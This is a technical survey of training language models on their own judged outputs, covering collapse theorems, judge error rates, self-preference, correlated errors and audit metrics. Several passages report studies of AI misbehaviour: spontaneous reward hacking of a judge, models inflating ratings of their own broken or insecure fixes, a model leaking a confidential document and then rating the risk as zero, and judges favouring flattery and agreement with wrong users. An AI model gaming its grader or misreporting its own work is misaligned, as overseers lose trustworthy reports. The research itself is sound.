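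Training can only select an answer that appears in the samples. The coverage coefficient is the average, over questions, of one divided by the probability of the favourite answer. If that probability is 1% on every question, the coefficient is 100, and a batch of 50 attempts has a 61% chance of not including the favourite. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. Reinforcement learning designed to explore unusual answers can avoid this growth, but the proof assumes that the model has extra structure.

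In tests with seven models and six sets of tasks, choosing the likeliest of 50 answers always beat picking one at random, but it beat greedy decoding only for some combinations. The researchers then trained on the chosen answers in four promising cases. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, improved on greedy decoding by 19% on MATH but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures probably overstate the typical gain, because the researchers hand-picked the cases and reported the best version saved during each run. Selection also lowered accuracy in some cases. GPT-3.5 got worse on GSM8K as the number of attempts grew, because short answers have higher probabilities and the selected ones skipped the reasoning.

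The theorems guarantee that a model will give its most likely answer, which may be wrong. Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 54%. Complete sharpening raises that to 70%, but accuracy on those 30 questions falls from 40% to zero.

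Song and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran the loop for several rounds on GSM8K. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, while the chance of at least one right answer among many attempts fell. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

### How good must the judge be?

Feng and colleagues derived a threshold for a simplified problem in which every example belongs to one of two classes. A generator supplies the labels, a judge filters them, and a new model trains only on what is left. With acceptance rates t and f as before, the breakdown point is

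e* = t / (t + f)

With unlimited data, the new model matches the best possible classifier if the generator's share of wrong labels is below a threshold, e*, and gets every case wrong if the share is above it. The threshold is 50% with no judge and 75% with a judge that accepts 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones.

The condition means that right labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. With unlimited data, the noise averages out and the model learns the rule that most labels follow. If most labels are wrong, more data only reinforces the wrong rule. If t exceeds f, judging improves the data, but wrong labels may still outnumber right ones.

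With limited data, the change is more gradual. In one simulation, a model trained on data from a weak judge did best with about 10,000 examples and got worse with more, as it learned the judge's bias more precisely. In the eigenvalue task, unfiltered data produced a model worse than the generator even with 10 million examples, 50 times the generator's own training set. Filtering with a perfect judge nearly doubled accuracy. The new model began to beat the generator when e* reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a judge that accepts every right answer and about half of the wrong ones. Because the generator was wrong 80% of the time, the two-class theorem would have required an e* above 0.80. The threshold was probably lower here because wrong eigenvalues scatter over many values, while in a two-class problem all wrong labels agree.

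A more capable model isn't always a better judge. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles, then kept the summaries that were most predictable to either Llama-2 itself or Llama-3, the better summariser. Training on Llama-2's selection produced a model that outperformed the generator, while training on Llama-3's selection worked about as well as training on a random one. Part of the gain came from new information in the articles, many of which the generator had not trained on.

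More attempts per question don't make up for a weak judge either. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and keeps trying until a judge accepts an answer, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers (t) and 30% of wrong ones (f). The accepted answer is right 43% of the time, however many attempts the developer allows. If the model can't answer the question at all, the judge has a 97% chance of accepting a wrong answer within ten attempts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) cites earlier work by Stroebl and colleagues that established this kind of limit for a single question, and extends it to repeated training.

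One analysis covers a set-up in which a cheap model answers, a stronger one checks, and the cheap model trains on corrected versions of the answers that the checker rejects. Wrong answers that the checker accepts are never corrected. According to the analysis, the final error therefore settles near (1 − p)f, where f is the share of answers that were wrong at the start and p is the share of those that the checker rejects. If 40% of answers are wrong and the checker accepts 30% of those, the final error is about 12%. Corrections may lower it if they also help the model avoid the mistakes that the checker accepted, and training on accepted answers as well keeps it higher.

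Rajput and colleagues confirmed the floor only in a synthetic model. When they tried the loop on real language models, the cheap model got worse, so there was no stable floor to measure. In one run on GSM8K, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single run, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

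### A little outside help can go a long way

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that outside information can be useful even when its quality is poor. In each round of the paper's setup, the model makes several attempts at every question and a quality check keeps the good ones. Questions with no good attempts go to a weak labeller, such as a hurried person, who gets only a fraction β of them right. The next model trains on the good attempts and all the labeller's answers, including the wrong ones.

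In each round, the labeller solves at least a fraction β of the remaining questions. The model can then reproduce those answers often enough for the check to find them, and they enter the training set permanently. If β is 10%, about a tenth of the original questions remain unsolved after 22 rounds and a hundredth after 44. In the limit, the model answers every question correctly. The method resembles boosting, a machine learning technique that concentrates each new round on the examples that earlier rounds got wrong.

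However, the theorem assumes that the quality check never makes a mistake, which is in doubt when a model grades itself. It also assumes that β stays the same as the questions get harder. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people who have solved the easiest problems will do worse on the rest, but argue that a better model could help them by supplying nearly correct drafts.

The paper's experiments trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for five rounds. On GSM8K, the model's test accuracy started at 22%. It fell to 15% with no selection, rose to 37% when only correct answers were kept, and rose to 45% with the full method. One round of training on human-written solutions gave 37%. On a small set of programming problems, the full method did no better on the test than simple filtering. The "weak labeller" in both cases was the original Gemma model allowed more attempts, with an answer key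 or program tests picking out its correct answers. The outside information came from the key and the tests, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the value of accurate checking than for the value of weak labels.

As with STaR's lucky guesses, checking answers against a key can leave bad reasoning in the training data. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes how two arithmetic mistakes can cancel out to give the right final answer, and how the faulty arithmetic then compounds over later rounds.

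### What happens when the same preference acts again and again

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a selector that sees K outputs and picks one, favouring those with a higher reward r. The next model trains on the picks. When K is large, one round changes the probability of an output x to

new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs)

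If one type of answer has a higher reward than another, each round multiplies the odds between them by the same factor. Suppose a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 80% of the time and everything else 40% of the time, which doubles the wrong answer's odds each round. If that answer starts with a 10% share, its odds are 1 to 9. After five rounds they are 32 to 9, a share of 78%. A weaker preference that raises the odds by 10% per round takes about 36 rounds to reach the same share.

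By the same arithmetic, a judge that favours right answers increases their share of the data, and it can increase the share of shared errors at the same time. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% are careless slips and 10% are a shared error. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 10% of the slips, but 90% of the shared errors because they sound more confident.

| Rounds | Wrong answer whose odds double | Mixed case: right answers | Mixed case: shared error |
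|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 80% | 15% |
| 2 | 31% | 82% | 17% |
| 5 | 78% | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 65% | 35% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 36% | 64% |

In the mixed case, accuracy jumps at first because the judge removes the slips. It peaks after two rounds and then declines as the shared error slowly becomes more common relative to the right answer. A developer who stopped testing after the second round would see only the improvement.

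Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model retrained only on its own curated output converges to the highest-reward outputs that the original model could produce, and that variation in reward vanishes. They tested this on a generator of small images in ten classes. When the selector favoured aeroplanes, nearly all the images were of aeroplanes within ten rounds. When it favoured images that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label, the proportions of the ten classes still became unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

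Adding fresh real data slows this down. With two-thirds real images in the mix, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose. The proof that the model stays close to the original data applies only if curated output makes up less than 1/K of the training mix, where K is the number of outputs the selector chooses from. With four outputs, the limit is a quarter. Real data offer less protection against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not offset an attacker's choices.

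### A narrow judge can speed up collapse

Keeping all the old data prevents runaway error when nobody selects the output, but may not be enough when the selection is biased. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital that can't share records and so judges synthetic patients by how closely they resemble its own. The hospital removes synthetic patients who are typical of other hospitals because they look like errors.

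In the mathematical version, each round fits a Gaussian to all the data so far, generates new points and keeps those closest to a target. Without selection, and with batches of 100 points, the fitted variance eventually settles at an average of 98% of its original value. With selection, the variance goes to zero and the mean moves to the target. This happens even though the original data stay in the pool, because the growing number of points near the target outweighs them.

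The variance falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds. With an exponent of 1/2, for example, it halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The decline is therefore fast at first and slower later, and stricter selection speeds it up. The proof assumes Gaussian data and a starting point near enough to the target, so it doesn't show how fast the variance would fall in language models. As a partial remedy, Qiao and colleagues had several institutions build a common reference without exchanging records, which reduced the loss of variety in their experiments.

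*No Model Required* (2026) cites a related 2025 result showing that a model trained over many rounds on data the judge has filtered approaches the centre of the judge's biased knowledge. The model reaches the true distribution only if the judge is perfect.

### Where language models depart from the theorems

The selection law of Ferbach and colleagues uses a fixed reward. When a model grades itself, the judge changes in every round along with the answerer. The theorem doesn't determine whether the judge would give a shared error higher scores as the error becomes more common, which could make the shares in the table rise faster, or improve and begin to reject it.

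Many of the proofs also assume that training reproduces the selected data exactly, but real training has side effects that can help or hurt the model. After one round, some of the models that Song and colleagues trained improved more than the filtering could explain, because they had learned to put the answer in the required format. In Rajput and colleagues' experiments, repeated training on difficult corrected examples broke the cheap model's output format, until its error rate approached 100%.

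Perhaps the most serious problem is that mistakes cluster by topic, while the simplest threshold results describe a judge by its average acceptance rates. Suppose 900 answers on ordinary subjects survive filtering and 90% of them are right, while 100 answers about one class of drugs survive and 20% of them are right. Overall, 83% of the 1,000 answers are right, which is well over half. But a language model can learn a different rule for each topic, and most of its training examples about those drugs are wrong. To apply the threshold, a developer would need to know t and f for each topic that matters.

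## Measurements of how well models judge their own work

The theorems about judged data take as given the rate t at which a judge accepts right answers and the rate f at which it accepts wrong ones. Researchers can measure both rates without training a model on the judge's verdicts. For a self-grading loop, the rates for the model's own answers matter most.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

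A popular method in 2023 had a model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the best-known gains came from using the answer key to decide when to stop. The model then revised only wrong answers, so it could not spoil a right one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but fell to 38.1% after one review without it, because the model often switched to another plausible option. GPT-4's accuracy without the key also fell, from 95.5% to 89.0% after two reviews on 200 questions from GSM8K. Rewording the review request reduced some of the losses, but no wording produced a gain.

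Reviewing also takes extra computing, which might raise accuracy more if used another way. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K questions, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Newer models do better, but mainly on certain tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had several of them review their answers, then counted how many changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. For the logic formulas in the table, a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The expert exam is the text-only, multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

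| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning puzzles | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic formulas | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

When models reviewed their answers on the logic formulas, where they can test each condition in turn, they almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Exam answers can't be checked this way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, changed nearly as many of them from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Song and colleagues found the same contrast between sudoku and trivia. Stav and colleagues didn't compare reviewing with a majority vote, so extra computation may explain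 some of the smaller gains.

Reasoning models may gain little from judging their own answers because they already check their work while answering. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of tasks. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek-R1 models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from judging their finished answers separately. The model has already missed any mistake left in a finished answer, so it is likely to miss it again in a second check of the same kind. Reasoning training also made the Qwen models accept more of their own wrong answers, though it made them better at solving problems. Song and colleagues had found that the relative benefit of self-judging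 grows with a model's original training, but they tested older models, which rarely checked their work unprompted.

A stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on a harder version of GSM8K, while a DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. But the DeepSeek model got 94% of its 500 questions right, so its figure is based on about five corrections among 30 errors. The study also shows that asking a model whether its answer is wrong can understate how many errors it would correct on a second try. The three models tested noticed between 10% and 82% of their mistakes, and the one that noticed the fewest, a Claude model, still corrected 29% when it tried again.

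Models also correct a mistake less often when it appears in their own reply than when it appears in the user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake in one place or the other and let the model continue. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the correction rate was on average 64.5% lower for mistakes in the model's own reply, a drop the paper calls the "blind spot". With a drop of that size, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message would correct only 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, so the models often had the knowledge to correct it.

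The result is less encouraging for errors that the models made themselves. Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as if a user had made them, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known the right answer to the rest, and a self-grading loop would keep those errors.

### Does a model favour its own answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), is a well-known early test of self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles, then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time.

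Without human ratings, the researchers could not say which summaries were better, but they could check whether the models' preferences were consistent with each other. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time, the figures would add up to more than 100%, so the judges couldn't both be following the same standard of quality. The real figures also added up to more than 100%. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and when the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, the models' preference for it increased along with their ability to recognise it. This supports the idea that models favour text because they recognise it as their own, though Panickssery and colleagues caution that the correlation doesn't prove it.

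Repeated revision can widen the gap between the score a model gives its work and the work's real quality. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models translate into English from languages such as Yoruba, criticise the result and revise it up to ten times. Each model scored its own translations from −25 to 0, with 0 being perfect. For three of the models, a graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth. GPT-4's scores were 8.1 points too high before revision and 14.6 points too high after the tenth, while the human scores showed no measurable improvement. For example, GPT-4 and the human rater both gave −11 to GPT-4's first translation of a sentence about diabetic mice. Two revisions later, GPT-4 gave the translation 0 and the human rater still gave it −11.

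But the procedure kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Under that rule, even a judge with purely random errors would end up too generous, because revisions that it overrates by chance are more likely to be kept. The growing gap is therefore a danger for any loop that selects by score, but only weak evidence that a model favors its own work. The experiment also didn't test whether the models were equally generous to other translators.

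A judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. To rule this out, researchers can test only questions where an answer key, program tests or other models show that the judge's answer was the worse one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this isn't enough. If a question was too hard for the model to answer, it may also be too hard for it to judge, and a judge that guesses will often vote for itself. They therefore replaced the judge's poor answer with an equally poor one from a different model, measured the judge's vote again, and counted only the difference between the two votes as self-preference.

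| Judge and test | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for other models' poor answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general exam (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general exam (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general exam (MMLU) | 35.5% | +0.3 points | 145 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, an average of only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained, but this varied widely between models. On several tests, the larger models still clearly preferred their own answers, while many small ones showed no such preference. GPT-4, one of the judges in the 2024 summary experiment, was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior, so differences between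 its preferences and GPT-4's could affect this result.

A wrong answer that the judge accepts because it is unsure harms training as much as one it accepts out of favouritism, and both raise f. The cause matters when a developer chooses a remedy, because switching to a different judge of equal ability would remove the favouritism but not the uncertainty.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for quality in another way in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by having models judge selections of story ingredients instead of writing. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but almost every judge ranked them among the highest. The researchers adjusted for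 the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. They found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. Because the models judged only ingredients, the study can't rule out that they prefer their own prose.

### Why a model goes easier on what it has just done

In all of these comparisons, the judge received finished work in a fresh prompt, but coding assistants often review their own changes in the same conversation where they made them. *Self-Attribution Bias*, by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), tests how this affects the ratings of ten frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely they were to be correct. In one condition, the fix appeared in a new conversation as if a user had supplied it. In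 the others, the model rated the fix in the same reply in which it wrote it, or in answer to a follow-up question.

When a model rated fixes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time (a measure known as AUROC). This fell to 89% when the model rated its fix in the same reply and to 92% in a follow-up. Ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, so raising the pass mark would not correct the problem. In one test of code with security flaws, models were five times as likely to approve the change. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently improve its ratings.

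A standard test of a judge would miss most of this. Developers usually test judges on a fixed set of answers written by people or other models, which they paste into the prompt. When Khullar and colleagues placed fixes from a different model where the judge's own reply would normally be, the AUROC stayed at 99%. Across many pairings of author and judge, the inflated ratings occurred mostly when the two were the same model. So a developer who measures f on answers from people or other models will underestimate it for a judge that grades its own new answers in the same conversation. A better test has the model generate new answers and judge them in exactly the format that the training loop will use. Moving the answer into a new conversation is also an easy way to avoid much of the bias.

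Simply telling the model who wrote the code typically changed average ratings by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. In the story-ingredient experiment, all ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own selection" than to those labelled "another language model", whoever had made the selection, but the average rise was only about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Both effects are small, and a label can probably sway ratings more on a matter of taste, such as a story idea, than on a bug fix.

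### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model can do the judging instead, but this helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The models' overall rate of agreement is a poor guide to whether they share mistakes, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Kim, Garg and colleagues took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. If two models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would match a third of the time. On one public set of test questions, the models matched 60% of the time. Pairs with the same developer or architecture matched more often, but large and accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different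 developers.

Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), instead measured how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Self-preference may therefore be the extreme case of a broader preference for similar models.

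The effect on f can be large. Suppose the answering model and the judge each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, and the judge accepts any answer that matches its own. If their errors are independent, the judge passes about 7% of the wrong answers. If instead the judge gets wrong half of the questions that the answering model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it passes 30% of the wrong answers.

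Lu and colleagues paired 12 models as solvers and judges. Judges accepted more of a solver's wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled the solver's. For judges from other model families, filtering the solver's answers also helped less as similarity rose. On average, a judge from another family helped more than one from the same family, and self-judging helped least.

Differences in model strength explain some of that ranking. A strong model that judges other families is often marking weaker models, which make more mistakes and more obvious ones, while its own answers leave less room for improvement. A cleaner test would keep the answers fixed and change only the judge. Still, like the two studies of shared errors, the result about similarity suggests that a second judge should come from a different family and that developers should test it on the answering model's real mistakes.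 A second judge is unlikely to help much with facts that neither model knows. The gains from judging were largest in mathematics and logic puzzles and smaller in tests of factual knowledge.

### What judges reward that people don't

When there is no right answer to check against, a judge can favor features that only look like quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) by rewriting answers so that, ideally, only one feature changed. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

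The general models preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. With 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about ten points, which is too little to explain the difference. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Reward models nearly always preferred lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs, so this preference doesn't count as a bias. Studies of judges therefore need human ratings of the same pairs to tell which preferences are biases.

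Some of the biases probably begin as small tendencies in human choices. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. The choice was often sensible, but a model can learn from it simply that lists are good.

Attempts to remove a bias can also reverse it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older reward model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to prevent this, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. They also scored a wrong answer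 higher when it was stated without a hedge.

Favoring answers that agree with a user who is wrong is more harmful than favoring flattery. Fein and colleagues tested for this using only questions where the reward model had ranked the right answer first, so ignorance would not explain its errors. When they added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt, the models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. They could reduce the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from the model's internal activity, but they could not reduce the bias toward agreement this way without also making the models less willing to agree with users who were right.

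Familiar style had a weaker effect. The researchers roughly estimated how closely a text matched a language model's style by comparing how predictable it was to that model and to a panel of others. Across 4,800 replies, the correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular pairs of reward model and style. Some styles earned higher rewards and others lower, so the effect is not simply a preference for the judge's own style.

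Tests like these compare two finished answers, but a model that revises its work to raise a judge's score can find what the judge overrates. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, from 2024, Pan and colleagues had one model act as both editor and judge of essays. The editor revised each essay in response to the judge's comments and scores. The judge's scores rose from revision to revision, but human ratings did not rise as much. Nobody had told the editor to exploit the judge, and the experiment involved no training. As with the translations, the score was least reliable after the model had worked to raise it.

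### When a biased judge is good enough

A judge's bias toward its own answers would skew a comparison between different models, but it may do no harm in a self-training loop, where all the candidate answers usually come from one model. If the judge adds a point to everything it wrote, every candidate gains the point and the ranking stays the same. The added point does matter when the judge accepts every answer above a fixed score, because more right answers and more wrong ones then pass.

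The bonus is more of a concern in the bug-fix ratings because it was larger for broken fixes, but a working fix still outscored a broken one 89% of the time. If a developer used those ratings to build pairs for preference training, about 89% of the pairs with one working and one broken fix would have the working fix marked as better. That may well be good enough, provided the other 11% don't share a pattern that the model can learn, but an average such as AUROC can't show whether they do.

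Flattery is more worrying because it pushes training in a consistent direction. Suppose flattering answers beat plain ones in 80% of comparisons, whatever the question, and the judge picks the best of many candidates in each round. The odds of a flattering answer would then quadruple each round under the selection law of Ferbach and colleagues. If 10% of answers were flattering at the start, 88% would be after three rounds. A test with fixed answers can't show whether real training would move that fast, because it measures the judge's preference before the answering model can adapt to it.

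## How to measure whether generated data is correct and varied

Whichever judge selected the examples, a developer can audit the resulting dataset before training on it. Correctness and variety need separate checks.

### Checking a random sample

The simplest audit is to draw examples at random and have experts mark them. If the experts find errors in a share e of n examples, the 95% margin of error is about

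1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

If 10% of a random sample of 400 examples are wrong, the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points, so the full dataset's error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The size of the full dataset hardly matters, but halving the margin requires checking four times as many examples. The Self-Instruct audit, which found 58% of 200 examples correct, has a margin of about seven points.

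A random sample reveals little about rare subjects. If 1% of the examples concern one class of drugs, a sample of 400 contains about four of them. Even if half of the examples about those drugs are wrong, there is a 6% chance that all four are right. A developer who cares about a topic therefore has to sample it separately. The margin of error also accounts only for chance in sampling, so a larger sample won't reveal a kind of error that the experts miss.

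A developer can run a larger audit by using hidden reference answers. The developer mixes questions with known answers into the ones the model generates, then compares the model's answers with a key the model can't access. This measures accuracy only on the developer's questions, which may be easier than the model's own or may have appeared in its original training data.

### Letting a judge mark the rest

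A model can mark far more examples than experts can, but the share it accepts is not the share that is right. Let a be the share of the dataset that the judge accepts. If p is the share that is right, and t and f are the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers, then a = pt + (1 − p)f, which rearranges to

p = (a − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a calibration set labeled by both people and the judge to estimate t, the share of correct examples the judge accepts, and f, the share of incorrect examples it accepts. If t is 90%, f is 30% and the judge accepts 66% of a dataset, then 60% of the dataset is correct.

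With a weak judge, small errors in measuring f can change the estimate a lot. If t is 90%, f is 80% and the judge accepts 86%, the formula again gives 60%. But if f is really 75%, the right figure is 73%, and if f is really 85%, it is 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and about using one calibration for several models when the judge marks some models' answers more accurately than others'. A self-training loop produces a new answering model every round, so the developer would need to measure t and f again each time.

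An ordinary audit also contains too few wrong answers to precisely measure f, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If 10% of 400 audited examples are wrong, f is estimated from only 40 answers. If the judge accepts half of them, the margin of error on f is about 15 percentage points.

### Why 90% agreement can be worthless

Many studies report how often a judge agrees with people, but this figure is misleading when most answers are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

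κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept its overall acceptance rate but decided independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person accepts 90 of 100 answers. The judge accepts 85 of those 90 and 5 of the other 10, so the two agree on 90 answers. By chance, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Two other judges in the table also agree with the person 90% of the time.

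| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share correct after judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Catches half the errors | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 94% |
| Catches every error | 80 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.62 | 100% |

A judge's overall kappa can still hide differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models judge chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with a human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but on individual criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion, they ranged from 0.34 to 1.

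Kappa becomes erratic when one verdict is very rare, because a handful of disagreements then determines the result. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), ratings of the form of legal summaries had a kappa of −0.11, although they matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) likewise found kappas near or below zero when judges checked coding agents for very rare kinds of rule-breaking. A low kappa may therefore mean that the judge is bad or that the sample contained too few bad cases to tell.

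For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which stay high when raw agreement is high. They are a poor choice for checking a filter. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is just twice the raw agreement minus one, so all three judges in the table score 0.80. AC1 ranks the judges in the wrong order, giving 0.89 to the one that accepts everything and 0.87 to the one that catches every error. Reporting t and f separately avoids the problem, provided there are enough wrong answers to measure f.

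### Counting repeated words

The measures of variety that take the least computation depend only on wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total. "The patient has a fever" and "The patient has a cough" together contain eight two-word runs, five of them different, so their score is 0.63.

Self-BLEU compares each text with the others using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. A high value means the data is repetitive. The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repeated passages compress well, so a high ratio also means repetition, although *SPA* (2026) uses the opposite convention.

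*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared such scores on news articles and on summaries by six models. The compression ratio captured most of the same information as slower measures, but text length distorted it. Journalists' articles averaged 452 words and had a ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's 55-word summaries had 2.36, which would make the journalists look more repetitive than the model. When the researchers cut all the summaries to the same length, the models' text scored as less varied than human text on both the compression ratio and self-BLEU.

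Word counts don't distinguish new ideas from new phrasings. Fifty rewordings of one arithmetic problem may score well for variety, and random strings of words would score higher than any real dataset.

### Measuring differences in meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of coordinates, ideally placing it near texts with similar meanings. The most common measure of spread is the average distance between pairs of texts, but this average may rise only slightly when a dataset covers ten times as many subjects. If the examples form equal groups, one per subject, with identical examples inside each group and nothing in common between groups, two examples drawn at random differ 90% of the time with ten groups and 99% of the time with a hundred.

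Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that counts the effective number of different examples. It starts with a table K of similarities between every pair of examples, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Dividing K by the number of examples gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, written λ, add up to 1. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

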